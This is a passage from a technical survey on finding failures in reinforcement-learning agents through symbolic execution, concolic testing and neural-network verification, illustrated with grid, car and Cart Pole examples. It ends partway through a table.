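Once the engine has followed every path of up to T steps, the tester has either a path condition for every way the agent can fail within those steps or a proof that it cannot fail within them. King notes that if a program's tree is finite and the tester has stated what counts as correct, exploring the whole tree is the same as proving the program correct. In one of King's examples, a program searches for a number in a sorted list of five unknown numbers, and the 11 leaves of its tree cover every such list.

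For the mouse that moves right and then down, the tree for nine moves contains nine failing paths, one for each safe position in the bottom row. The tree also proves that the mouse cannot enter the trap within nine moves from any higher row.

These conclusions hold only if the engine models all the code exactly as the computer runs it. If the mouse moved in steps of 0.1, ten steps from x = 9 should bring it to exactly 10, but in standard 64-bit arithmetic it ends up at 9.999999999999996. The test x == 10 fails, and the mouse misses the trap. An engine that calculates with exact real numbers would report a failure that never happens. The tester can catch this by running the simulator from the reported state, but rounding can also cause failures that the engine doesn't report, and this check can't find those.

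The solver must also be able to decide every formula it is given, but King points out that no theorem prover can decide all the formulas that even a simple programming language can produce. *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaffari, 2025) gives a harder example, in which a step function adds a + cos(3p) to the speed v, then adds the new speed to the position p. It pays a reward if the new position is exactly 0.5, which requires P + V + A + cos(3P) = 0.5. Many solvers can't handle the cosine, so Ghaffari and colleagues use a second solver, dReal, for such functions. If no solver can decide whether a path is possible, the engine can either follow it and risk a false report, or abandon it and risk missing a failure.

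Finally, the result covers only T steps. Sometimes k-induction can extend it to episodes of any length, as *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) describes for neural-network agents. The tester first checks that the first k states of every episode are safe. The solver then looks for k safe states in a row, starting from any state, that lead to an unsafe one. If there are none, no episode can fail.

Suppose the mouse with the right-then-down policy may start only in the second row or higher. With k = 9, the proof fails because the second check includes positions the mouse never visits from its permitted starts. One path in that check passes through the nine safe positions from (1, 1) to (9, 1) and then enters the trap. With k = 10, the proof succeeds because the bottom row has only nine safe positions. The mouse can therefore never enter the trap from a permitted start, however long the episode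 lasts.

### Concolic execution

Concolic execution, short for "concrete and symbolic", runs the program on ordinary numbers while recording the path condition. *DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005) introduced a tool that starts from a random input, negates one test in the resulting path condition, and uses a solver to find an input that takes the other branch. It then runs the program on that input and repeats.

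Suppose the tool tests a move to the right, starting at (4, 7). The run records the conditions X < 10 and X + 1 ≠ 10. Negating the second condition gives X + 1 = 10, so the solver changes X to 9 and leaves Y at 7. The run from (9, 7) reaches the wall and adds two more conditions, Y ≠ 2 and Y ≠ 1. Negating the last one gives Y = 1, and the third run, from (9, 1), enters the trap.

The method also works over several steps. Godefroid and colleagues tested a controller that should turn on the air conditioning whenever the room is hot and the door is closed. It receives one message at a time and stores the state of the room between messages. With one message, their tool tried every path in six runs and found no error. With two, it found in seven runs that the air conditioning stays off if the door closes before the room becomes hot. Each message is a 32-bit number, so a random pair has a 1 in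 2⁶⁴ chance of triggering this error.

Concolic execution is sound, because every failure it reports has occurred in an actual run. It is complete only if the search finishes. Godefroid and colleagues prove that if their tool finishes without finding an error, no input can cause one. The tool finishes only if it has tried every path and never had to simplify a formula in a way that might hide a path. Otherwise it runs until the tester stops it.

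*Symbolic Execution For Software Testing* explains that when the solver can't solve a formula, the tool can simplify it by replacing a symbol with its value from the current run, which lets the search continue. Suppose the solver can't handle cosines, and the current run of Ghaffari's step function has P = 0 and A = 0. Fixing both values reduces the condition to V + 1 = 0.5, and the solver returns V = −0.5. But if the tester requires the speed V to be zero or more, the simplified condition has no solution. The tool would miss the branch on this run, although P = 1 with a speed of about 0.49 could reach it.

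The engine can also predict the wrong path if it misses something the code does. The new input then takes an unintended branch, which Baldoni and colleagues call a path divergence. They cite one tool with divergences in over 60% of cases. A divergence never produces a false failure, but it wastes a run and may leave the intended path untested.

External code is a common cause of these problems. A concolic tool can run a library function without reading its source, but it then records only the returned numbers, not how they depend on the inputs. *ConcoLixir* (2026) notes that this still limits tools for Python, the language of many reinforcement-learning environments. When a Python simulator passes its physics calculations to a compiled library, the tool can run the whole episode but cannot track how the starting state affects the result.

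## Why execution trees outgrow complex simulators

Exhaustive symbolic execution finds every failure in a program as small as the mouse's room. The argument that it can't do this for a complex simulator has four parts: paths multiply with every step, physics produces formulas that are hard to solve, the engine can't analyze much of the code, and every random draw adds an unknown. Each part has a reasonable reply, but most of the replies only move the difficulty elsewhere.

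### Paths multiply with every step

One step of the mouse program has 20 combinations of an action and a path. If any combination could follow any other, two steps would give 20² = 400 paths and ten steps would give 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³. An engine that followed a million paths per second would need about four months for ten steps and over six years for eleven.

Most of these combinations are impossible. For example, a mouse that has just moved left can't be at the right wall. If the mouse starts at one of the room's 100 whole-number positions, only 113 of the 400 two-move combinations can happen. Each starting position and series of actions produces exactly one path, so ten moves can produce at most 100 × 4¹⁰ paths, or about 10⁸, which is about 100,000 times fewer than the first estimate.

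The lower limit still quadruples with each move, and after 200 moves it exceeds 10¹²². Fixing a policy removes the choice of action and leaves at most one path per starting position, although a neural network adds branches of its own. That upper limit is low only because the room is so small. A car's distance and speed can take billions of values, so a limit of one path per starting state hardly restricts the number of paths. If each step has just one test that can go either way, 200 steps can produce 2²⁰⁰ paths, or about 10⁶⁰.

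A single step can also contain many branches. In *Symbolic Execution in Practice*, Bailey and Nicholas (2025) describe a program that checks several input characters in sequence, and each check doubles the number of paths. A driving simulator that checks separately whether each of ten cars is close enough to matter could produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths per step.

### Cutting the tree down

Engines can avoid following every path in several ways. The simplest is pruning, which skips branches that no input can reach. Pruning never discards a reachable failure, but it adds a solver query at every branch. Baldoni and colleagues describe a refinement that reuses the solver's answers. When the solver finds a contradiction, the engine identifies the few statements that cause it and discards other paths that contain them.

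Merging joins paths that have split. After a move to the right, the mouse is at X + 1 if it was free to move and at X if the wall stopped it. The engine can keep one path instead of two by storing x as "X + 1 if X < 10, otherwise X". This loses no information. After ten moves to the right there is still only one path, but x holds ten nested choices that the solver has to work through. According to Baldoni and colleagues, the larger formulas can add more solving time than the merging saves. Some engines therefore merge two states only if later tests rarely use the variables in which they differ.

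A third remedy is to analyse a function once and reuse the result as a summary. The step function runs at every time step, so its summary would be reused often. But the mouse's summary still contains all 20 paths, so for ten moves the solver has to choose among them ten times. Loops are harder to summarise. Early methods handled only loops that add a fixed amount to a variable on each pass, and Baldoni and colleagues list summarising nested loops precisely as an open problem.

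An engine can also learn from paths that did not fail. Suppose it finds that a mouse at x = 6 cannot reach the trap at x = 10 in three moves, because the trap is at least four moves away. The engine can record that no failure is possible with three moves left and x ≤ 6, and skip every later path that meets this condition. In the best case, this reduces the number of paths exponentially. However, working out the conditions slows the engine at first, and it is difficult in long loops, where very many paths pass through the same line of code.

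All of these remedies can preserve completeness. Limiting the number of steps or loop passes does not, because the search misses any failure beyond the limit. Adding computers doesn't reduce the number of paths. If that number quadruples with every move, 1,000 computers can search only about five moves deeper than one can in the same time.

Many tools can't explore every path, so they prioritize which to follow next. In *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to KLEE, a widely used engine for C and C++ programs. They observed that loops can use up KLEE's time because each extra pass counts as a new path. They had a language model mark code that looked vulnerable, then steered KLEE towards that code and out of loops that contained none of it.

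Across 11 real programs, the method found 87 distinct security violations, while KLEE's built-in random path selection found 81. A version that avoided loops but ignored the marks ran more of the programs' code but found only 61. Choosing paths by a score also makes symbolic execution a heuristic search. It can find failures sooner, but if time runs out before it has explored every path, it can't show that there are no others.

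### Cart Pole: few branches, hard formulas

It would be natural to conclude that a simulator with few branches is easy to analyse. Cart Pole is a counterexample. Its state consists of the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle θ and the pole's speed of rotation ω. In the usual version, each step lasts 0.02 seconds and updates the pole as follows, where F is a push of 10 or −10 on the cart:

```
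θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + 0.02 ωₜ
ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ + 0.02 αₜ

     9.8 sin θₜ − cos θₜ (Fₜ + 0.05 ωₜ² sin θₜ) / 1.1
αₜ = ------------------------------------------------
           0.5 (4/3 − 0.1 cos² θₜ / 1.1)
```

These equations contain no if statements. Once the pushes are fixed, the only branches come from testing whether the pole has tilted too far or the cart has left the track. At each step, one path continues and a few end, so the tree grows in proportion to the number of steps.

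Ghaffari and colleagues call Cart Pole's path conditions trivial. Their method divides the mouse's room into 51 regions but puts every Cart Pole state into one. A tester can't use that region to decide where to look, because it includes both states where the pole is about to fall and states where it is safe.

The difficulty is in the formulas. If the pole starts at angle Θ with rotation speed Ω, its angle after one step is Θ + 0.02Ω. After two steps, the formula for the angle contains sin Θ, cos Θ and Ω². By the fourth step, it contains the sine of an expression that itself contains a sine. A fall after 100 steps may correspond to just one path, but its path condition is nested dozens of layers deep.

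The engine can avoid the nesting by giving each intermediate value its own name. The formula then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, but each step adds four unknowns, so after 100 steps the solver has 400 unknowns linked by non-linear equations.

A tester could make every equation linear, which solvers handle well, by replacing sin θ with θ and cos θ with 1 and dropping the ω² term. The episode ends when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees, and within that range sin θ differs from θ by less than 1%. But the solver is then analysing a slightly different simulator. The tester can check any fall it finds by running the original. Even if the solver proves that the simplified pole never falls, the original might still fall, unless the tester can also prove that the two stay close enough together.

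### Why solvers struggle with physics

An algorithm can decide any formula over the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison, but in the worst case its running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. No algorithm can decide every formula that also contains sines.

Simulators don't calculate with real numbers, though. They use floating-point numbers, which store a fixed number of digits and round the result of each operation. Bagnara, Carlier and colleagues (2013), in *Exploiting Binary Floating-Point Representations for Constraint Propagation*, give an example of a path with two conditions:

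```
x > 0
x + 1,000,000,000,000 = 1,000,000,000,000
```

No real number satisfies both conditions. But single-precision numbers have only 24 significant binary digits, so near 10¹² they are 65,536 apart. Adding less than 32,768, half that gap, makes no difference after rounding, so every single-precision x between 0 and 32,768 satisfies both conditions. A solver that assumes real numbers would classify this path as impossible, and the engine would prune it and miss any failure on it.

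The opposite mistake, a false report like the one for the mouse that moved in steps of 0.1, is also possible. For example, every real number between 0 and 10,000 satisfies both x < 10,000 and x + 10¹² > 10¹², but no single-precision number does.

Rounding errors also build up over many steps. Bagnara and colleagues cite a Patriot missile battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, whose tracking software ran continuously during the first Gulf War. Small errors in each calculation accumulated until the battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 US soldiers. A simulator also repeats its calculations at every step, so the results of a symbolic execution engine that ignores rounding can drift from the simulator's actual behavior.

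Solvers that treat rounding exactly often translate the arithmetic into logic on individual bits. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, so multiplying two such numbers involves 53 × 53 = 2,809 pairs of bits, before any rounding. *Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic* (2026) shows how much this can matter by posing the same questions about dot products, which multiply pairs of numbers and add the results, in both integer and floating-point arithmetic.

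| Pairs of numbers | Integer version (cvc5 solver) | Floating-point version (Bitwuzla solver) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 4 | 0.89 seconds | 499 seconds |
| 8 | 4.78 seconds | At least 69,238 seconds (19 hours) |

The choice of solver also mattered. In floating point, cvc5 hit its one-hour limit even with two pairs. Physics code full of sines and divisions rarely has an equivalent integer version, so a tester usually can't avoid the problem by switching to integers.

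Testers who only want to find failures can also treat the formula as an optimization problem. They define a score that reaches zero when every condition holds, then adjust the inputs to lower it. *Scalable Floating-Point Satisfiability via Staged Optimization* (2026) takes this approach, and *parSAT* (2025) runs searches in parallel. The first study compared its results with those of complete solvers, which can also prove that a formula has no solution. On one especially hard formula, none of the complete solvers finished within 48 hours. But an optimizer's failure to find a solution doesn't prove that none exists, and *parSAT* proposes combining its search with an ordinary solver.

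Solvers can handle some floating-point code. *Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless* (2026) used three solvers to check Scala programs. In two sets of benchmarks, one based on a library of mathematical functions, the solvers settled every condition they received, though the study left out one function from that library because it ran out of memory. These results concern individual functions, whereas a failure after 200 steps involves 200 linked copies of the simulator's physics. It is also hard to predict which formulas will be slow to solve. *Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers* (2026) calls solvers' performance on floating-point formulas "expensive and unpredictable".

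### Code the engine cannot read

A large simulator relies on a lot of code that its developers did not write. CARLA, the driving simulator described earlier, runs on Unreal Engine, a game engine that handles its graphics and physics. A tester can ignore the graphics code if the policy receives only distances and speeds, but not if it receives camera images, because the graphics code then affects every action. A 200 × 200 image has 40,000 pixels, and the brightness of each depends on the positions of the car and everything around it.

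A concolic tool can run a physics library but cannot track how the starting state affects the library's results. It could instead assume that the library may return any value of the right type, as DART, the concolic tool introduced earlier, does for external functions. Suppose a car is 100 metres from an obstacle and the simulator calls the library to compute the distance between them one second later. The tool could choose zero and report a crash that the real library would never produce.

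A more accurate approach is to write a simplified model of the library that the engine can read. This takes a lot of work, and one tool that Baldoni and colleagues describe models more than 70 library and operating-system functions. They also cite a warning from the developers of the tool S²E that such models are rarely fully accurate and soon go out of date when the original code changes. S²E instead runs the program and all its supporting software in an emulated computer, which it copies for each path. This removes the need for models but adds considerable overhead.

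A tester could also train a neural network to learn the model. In *Neuro-Symbolic Execution*, Shen, Ramesh and colleagues (2018) ran code that their tool could not analyse on sample inputs and trained a network to predict its outputs. The tool then looked for inputs that satisfied both the network and the ordinary path conditions. It found working attacks on 13 of 14 programs with difficult conditions. For a simulator, such a network might learn a car's braking distance on different surfaces. Because the network is an approximation, the tester has to run each reported failure in the real simulator, and a search that finds no failures does not prove that the real code has none.

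Parallel code causes a different problem. If two threads each perform ten operations on shared data, the operations can interleave in 184,756 ways, and each order may give a different result. The order matters even when the threads only add floating-point numbers. For example, in single precision, (10¹² − 10¹²) + 1 equals 1, but 10¹² + (−10¹² + 1) equals 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding. Simulators that spread their physics calculations over many processors can therefore give slightly different results from the same inputs.

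*On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) tested three popular tools on small programs that each hide a piece of code behind one obstacle to symbolic execution, such as parallel threads, floating-point numbers or external functions. Angr solved 21 of the programs, about a third, while KLEE solved nine and Triton three.

Language models have since made these obstacles much easier to get around. *Symbolon* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) uses a language model to rewrite programs into forms that KLEE can analyse more easily. The model might replace two threads with a single sequence of operations, or a call to a mathematical function with a comparison of whole numbers. On 53 of the small programs, KLEE ran all of the code in 12 without the rewriting and in 50 with it.

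The rewritten program can behave somewhat differently from the original because Zhu and colleagues use it only to generate inputs. They then run those inputs on the original program, so any failure they find there is real. A language model might similarly replace a simulator's detailed collision code with simple rectangles to find promising starting states. But exploring the rewritten program's entire execution tree would not prove that the original is safe.

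### Failures that depend on chance

Each random draw needs its own symbol, so if a gust of wind pushes a car at each of 100 steps, the solver has 100 extra unknowns. Ghaffari and colleagues eliminate these unknowns by asking whether any values of the draws would make the path possible. This leaves a condition on the starting state alone, but the regions for different paths can overlap. On the slippery floor described earlier, a mouse that starts at (8, 1) may slide into the trap or stop safely at (9, 1), so that state belongs to both regions. Their method then has to split the regions further, which takes more solver queries.

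The solver also doesn't account for how likely the draws are. If the mouse slides on 10% of its moves, a failure that requires ten slides in a row has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, but the solver treats it the same as a failure that requires only one slide. A tester could receive a long list of real failures that would almost never happen.

One response is to exclude unlikely combinations of random draws. Ten moves have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of sliding and not sliding, but only 56 contain two slides or fewer, and those account for 93% of the probability. Analysing only these 56 saves a lot of work but misses any failure that needs three or more slides.

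The probability of each path is easy to calculate for the sliding mouse but much harder for the windy car. Each gust changes the car's speed, which affects all later positions, so the failing combinations of 100 gusts form an irregular region in 100 dimensions. The practical way to estimate the probability of landing in such a region is usually to draw combinations of gusts at random and count how many fall inside, which is very close to running the simulator at random.

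Failures can also be awkward to reproduce. Simulators usually compute their random numbers from a seed. A 64-bit seed allows at most 2⁶⁴ sequences of draws, while ten independent 53-bit draws would allow 2⁵³⁰, so the solver may return a sequence that no seed produces. The tester can feed that sequence directly into the simulator, but only by replacing its random number generator.

### How far current tools get

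In some of the most detailed recent measurements, Zhu and colleagues ran KLEE on 32 widely used programs of between 2,298 and 283,323 lines. They tested 16 strategies for choosing the next path, and each run lasted 12 hours. The table shows average results for five programs, before and after a language model rewrote them.

| Program | Lines of code | Peak memory: original / rewritten | Solver time per query: original / rewritten |
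|---|---|---|---|
| cJSON (reads data files) | 2,298 | 26.8 / 24.2 GB | 0.28 / 0.26 seconds |
| gzip (compresses files) | 4,074 | 1.1 / 1.0 GB | 192 / 4.2 seconds |
| Vim (text editor) | 112,907 | 19.1 / 0.9 GB | 143 / 0.6 seconds |
| SQLite (database) | 116,524 | 26.4 / 0.8 GB | 5.0 / 0.01 seconds |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 283,323 | 17.0 / 2.3 GB | 12.4 / 0.04 seconds |

A program's length is a poor predictor of how hard it is to execute symbolically. cJSON is the smallest of the 32 programs, but it used more memory than OpenSSL, which is over 100 times as long. gzip used little memory but had the slowest queries. As with Cart Pole, a program can be hard because its formulas are slow to solve, even when it has relatively few paths to store.

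The rewriting let KLEE run 3.69 times as many lines, averaged over the programs. Even so, with one common strategy it ran an average of 5,336 lines per program, or about 13% of the code. Some of the rest may be impossible to reach with the options that Zhu and colleagues chose, but these runs were clearly far from exhaustive.

The inputs were typically between 20 and 300 bytes. The 15 numbers that set up a BipedalWalker test would be 120 bytes, so a simulator's starting configuration is not unusually large. The bigger problem is that a simulator does arithmetic on those numbers for hundreds of steps, whereas most of the 32 programs read commands or files.

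Developers write many reinforcement-learning environments in Python, which has less advanced symbolic-execution tools. Zhu and colleagues tried one, CrossHair, on two of Python's standard modules for reading data files. In 12 hours, it ran 141 lines across the two modules before the rewriting and 393 after.

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested a simulator. Nobody appears to have published a case of running a symbolic execution engine on a full driving or robotics simulator, although failed attempts may have gone unreported. Ghaffari and colleagues analysed eight much smaller environments, including the mouse's room, a braking car and a version of MountainCar. Their method divided each environment into between 33 and 184 regions, and even for these it covered only one step at a time.

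For very large programs, engineers usually analyse one part at a time. Zhu and colleagues applied symbolic execution to the Linux kernel functions that handle requests from other programs, then used the results to guide a fuzzer, which found 21 previously unknown bugs. A tester could similarly analyse a driving simulator's collision check by itself, with symbols for the cars' positions. However, this analysis doesn't account for which positions the rest of the simulator can produce, so it may report an error for two cars that overlap at the start, even if the simulator never places them that way.

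## What a neural-network policy adds to the problem

With a fixed policy, the engine does not have to try every action. But if the policy is a neural network, every path condition contains the network's whole calculation once for each decision the agent makes.

### Each unit is a branch

Most policies that researchers verify consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This works like an if statement, so a symbolic execution engine can explore two branches, one where the unit is "on" (the sum is positive) and one where it is "off".

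Suppose the car decides once a second whether to brake or coast. It never exceeds 20 m/s and, with the same brakes as before, needs v²/10 metres to stop. A small network with two ReLUs, a and b, makes the decision:

```
a = max(0, v − 5)
b = max(0, v − 15)
brake if d < 1.5v + 1.5a + 0.5b, otherwise coast
```

Once the engine knows which units are on, the network reduces to a simple rule.

| Speed | a | b | The car brakes if d is below |
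|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 m/s | Off | Off | 1.5v |
| Above 5, up to 15 m/s | On | Off | 3v − 7.5 |
| Above 15 m/s | On | On | 3.5v − 15 |

Two units have four on-off patterns, but b can't be on while a is off, so only three occur. With two actions for each pattern, the engine follows six paths. One of them leads into a bad state:

- 15 < v ≤ 20, so both units are on.
- d ≥ 3.5v − 15, so the car coasts.
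- d − v < v²/10, so a second later the car can no longer stop.

A solver might return v = 20 and d = 57. The car coasts to 37 metres, where it needs 40.

Concolic execution also works on neural networks. A run from 50 metres at 12 m/s turns unit a on and leaves unit b off. Negating the test for b gives v > 15, and the solver returns a higher speed, at which the network uses a different rule. In a network with 128 units, each run has 128 tests that can be negated. Each query is fairly easy if the tool fixes which units are on and off, because the network is then linear. However, neural-network code usually runs in a compiled library, so the tool has to read the weights and construct the tests itself.

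### How many patterns can occur

A typical small policy has two layers of 64 units. Its 128 units have 2¹²⁸ on-off patterns, or about 3 × 10³⁸, but most of these can't occur.

Take a single layer of 64 units with two inputs. Each unit switches on along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs. A new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so 64 lines divide the plane into at most 1 + 64 + 2,016 = 2,081 regions. Within each region the pattern stays the same. With four inputs, as in Cart Pole, the maximum is the sum of C(64, i) for i from 0 to 4:

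1 + 64 + 2,016 + 41,664 + 635,376 = 679,121

With four inputs, one layer of 64 units can divide the input space into at most 679,121 regions, far fewer than its 2⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) activation patterns. A second layer of 64 units can divide each region into at most 679,121 smaller ones, so the two layers together have at most about 5 × 10¹¹ regions. The reduction is smaller with more inputs. With 25 inputs, one layer of 64 units can have about 10¹⁸ regions, roughly a twentieth of the number of patterns.

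Real networks usually have far fewer regions than the maximum. According to earlier work cited in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022), the average is at most about the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, however many layers the network has. For 128 units and four inputs, that is about 3 × 10⁸. Training doesn't seem to change the number of regions much. Cohan and colleagues trained policies for simulated robots and counted the region boundaries each robot crossed along a fixed path. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the count rose by only about 50% during training.

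The number of possible region sequences multiplies with each decision the agent makes. If each of ten decisions could fall in any of 679,121 regions, there would be about 10⁵⁸ sequences. As with the mouse, most of these are impossible. The car never speeds up, so its two units can switch off but never back on. Over ten decisions, its three patterns can therefore form at most 66 sequences, rather than 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

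Cart Pole has no such simple restriction. If its physics were linear, 200 copies of a 64-unit policy would form one very deep network with 12,800 units and the same four inputs. If the estimate for average networks applied here, this network would have about 3 × 10¹⁶ regions, which would take an engine 850 years to check at a million per second.

### How network verifiers avoid listing patterns

A network verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output, and looks for an input in the range whose output breaks the condition. Modern verifiers usually calculate bounds that cover many activation patterns at once rather than checking the patterns one by one.

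Suppose a tester wants to check that the car, at any speed from 10 to 20 m/s, brakes whenever the obstacle is less than two seconds away. The network brakes when the obstacle is closer than B = 1.5v + 1.5a + 0.5b, so the rule holds if B is at least 2v. The crudest method bounds each side separately. B is at least 22.5 and 2v is at most 40, so B − 2v is at least −17.5. This negative bound doesn't show whether the rule holds, because the method compares B at 10 m/s with 2v at 20 m/s.

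The verifier can get better bounds by keeping v in the formula. Unit a is on throughout this range, so it equals v − 5. Unit b may be on or off, but its output is never below 0. Therefore B ≥ 1.5v + 1.5(v − 5) = 3v − 7.5, and B − 2v ≥ v − 7.5, which is at least 2.5 in this range. This proves the rule without the verifier having to decide whether b is on. The method is a relaxation, in which the verifier replaces the bent graph of a ReLU with straight lines above and below it.

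When the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the verifier splits the problem. It could consider speeds up to 15 m/s, where b is off, separately from higher speeds, where b is on. It then calculates tighter bounds for each part and splits again if necessary. This procedure is called branch and bound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools have converged on it and use graphics cards to calculate the bounds quickly.

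One of the competition's benchmarks, ACAS Xu, shows how much this helps. Its networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so it has 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Early verifiers took between seconds and days to answer each of the benchmark's 186 questions, and some runs never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per question.

Splitting may not end soon. The underlying problem is NP-hard, and Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that branch and bound can need exponentially many splits in the worst case. Rounding also causes problems, as it does in simulators. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a condition on one computer but not on another. They scored the competition twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth.

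### What a verifier can establish about one decision

Verifiers are most useful for questions about a single decision. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The tester asks whether the robot ever chooses to move forward, allowing for a small error in each sensor reading. This query contains the policy but not the simulator, so complicated physics doesn't make it harder.

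The most detailed recent results concern agents that manage computer networks. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) studied three of them: Aurora, the data-sending agent mentioned earlier; Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streaming video; and CMARS, which divides radio capacity between groups of users. The study checked each agent's policy over wide ranges of inputs instead of only near a few chosen ones.

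Zangooei and colleagues put two copies of the policy into one query and gave them slightly different inputs. For example, Pensieve should not sharply lower the video quality when the connection gets faster. It has six quality levels, and six pairs of choices count as a drop of three or more levels. The verifier checks separately whether each pair is possible. Zangooei and colleagues allowed ten minutes for each check and tried up to three verifiers.

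For the CMARS policies with two layers of 32 units, one verifier answered all 532 questions. Some answers were alarming. In one case, when the network had little traffic and few active devices, changing the inputs by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 made CMARS allocate 29 of a maximum 30 units of capacity instead of 3.

The verification results for Aurora depended on how far its inputs could vary. Its policy had nine inputs and three layers of 128 units. When each input could vary over the middle 70% of its range, all three verifiers proved that small input changes never made Aurora clearly switch between speeding up and slowing down. This covered only about 4% of the input space by volume, since 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04. Over the full ranges, one verifier found such a switch and the other two ran out of time.

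Verifiers left more questions unanswered for larger networks. Zangooei and colleagues trained two versions of Pensieve, with about 103,000 and 27,000 parameters, that earned nearly identical rewards. Verifying the smaller one produced about 45% fewer timeouts. An engineer who plans to verify a policy therefore has a good reason to train the smallest network that performs well enough. The choice of verifier also mattered. Of the questions answered for the larger version, about 60% were answered by only one of the two verifiers.

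The original Aurora used smooth activation functions that many verifiers can't handle, so the team analysed a version retrained with ReLUs, which performed about as well. Their proofs apply to that version. Transformers pose similar problems because their attention mechanism isn't piecewise linear.

Some tools map all the inputs that lead to an unsafe choice. This is close to what a tester needs to find states that precede failures, but the map doesn't show which unsafe choices end in one. Marzari and colleagues compare several such tools. On one aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while PREMAP found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. For Cart Pole, PREMAP found about three quarters of the region in 32 seconds. It marked no safe inputs as unsafe in either task. Sampling-based tools were usually faster but mislabelled up to 0.5% of inputs.

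### From one decision to a whole episode

A policy can pass a check on every decision and still cause a crash. The car's network satisfies the two-second rule at every speed from 10 to 20 m/s, yet the car crashes when it starts from 57 metres at 20 m/s, because the rule doesn't require it to brake early enough.

A bad decision may also occur only in a state the agent never reaches. If every episode starts at 100 metres and 20 m/s, the car coasts to 80, 60 and 40 metres, then brakes and stops just in time. It never visits 57 metres. A verifier that checks only single decisions would still report the fault there, because its query doesn't exclude states the car can't reach.

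A tester can return to bounded model checking and k-induction to cover several decisions. The tool in *Reinfier and Reintrainer* joins k copies of the policy into one large network and passes that network to an ordinary network verifier. The second check in k-induction uses k + 1 copies. For a policy with 128 units and a run of 200 steps, the combined query contains 25,600 ReLUs as well as all of the simulator's physics.

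Researchers have managed this for short sequences in simple environments. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports two proofs about an earlier version of Aurora with only 48 ReLUs. The first shows that Aurora must eventually send faster if network conditions stay excellent. The solver looked for two consecutive decisions, starting from any state, in which conditions were excellent and Aurora did not speed up. It found none, so while conditions stay excellent, Aurora speeds up at least once in every two decisions, however long the run lasts. The second proof, which required sequences of five decisions, shows that Aurora must eventually slow down if conditions stay poor.

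The table compares these proofs with the single-decision results.

| Source | Agent | Network | Successive decisions | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zangooei and colleagues | CMARS | Two layers of 32 units | 1 | Answered all 532 questions | Under 10 minutes each |
| Zangooei and colleagues | Aurora, 9 inputs | Three layers of 128 units | 1 | Proved for 70% of each range, violated over the full ranges | Under 10 minutes each |
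| *Towards Scalable Verification* | Aurora, 30 inputs | One layer of 48 units | 2 | Proved for endless runs | A few seconds |
| *Towards Scalable Verification* | Aurora, 30 inputs | One layer of 48 units | 5 | Proved for endless runs | About 4.5 hours |

The last two rows concern different properties, so the longer sequence may not account for all the extra time. The 2021 proofs also used an older verifier on a six-core desktop, and current tools might be much faster. But even five copies of that network have only 240 ReLUs, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network.

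Aurora's environment is also much simpler than a driving simulator. Its inputs are measurements from the last ten decisions, so two successive inputs share nine sets of measurements. The query requires these to match and lets the newest set take any value that fits the assumed conditions, so it needs no model of how data moves through the internet. A car's next position depends on its physics, and a query that let it take any value would report impossible crashes.

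Bounds also get looser with every step. If each step widens the verifier's range of possible states by 10% relative to the true range, the verifier's range is about 200 million times too wide after 200 steps. Splitting the starting states into smaller sets helps, but the number of sets grows quickly. Marzari and colleagues call scalability the main obstacle to verifying whole episodes and note that the field has no standard benchmarks for it. Policies with memory are even harder to verify, because the verifier must also determine which memory states can occur in a real episode.

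It is easier to prove that one particular long failure exists. Cyranka, Church and Lessard did this in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) for a pendulum and a cart that has to swing a pole upright. They searched for starting states from which a controller with a high average reward kept failing. They then tracked each failed run with intervals wide enough to contain every rounding error. For one run of 1,000 steps, they had to calculate with 163 significant bits instead of the usual 53 to keep the intervals narrow enough.

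Cyranka and colleagues also proved that a deep neural-network controller can get stuck in an endless loop. A simulation can't prove this, since rounding might create a loop that doesn't exist in the exact equations, or hide one that does. They wrote the loop as a set of equations in which each state leads to the next and the last leads back to the first, then proved that an exact solution lies close to the one the computer had found. The proof shows that the controller can fail forever, but it doesn't show how many other starting states lead to failure.

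### Proving that every step is safe

A tester can sometimes prove that an entire episode is safe by checking only one decision step. The tester chooses a set of safe states and shows that no decision made in the set leads out of it. An episode that starts in the set therefore stays in it.

For the car, a natural choice is the set of states from which it can still stop, d ≥ v²/10. The original network fails the check because it coasts out of the set from 57 metres at 20 m/s. Suppose an engineer repairs it by changing the weight on b from 0.5 to 1.5. Braking always keeps the car in the set, since v²/10 assumes that the car brakes. Coasting reduces d by v metres and happens only when d is at least the network's braking distance B, so the tester needs to show that B − v − v²/10 is never negative.

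| Speed | Braking distance B | B − v − v²/10 |
|---|---|---|
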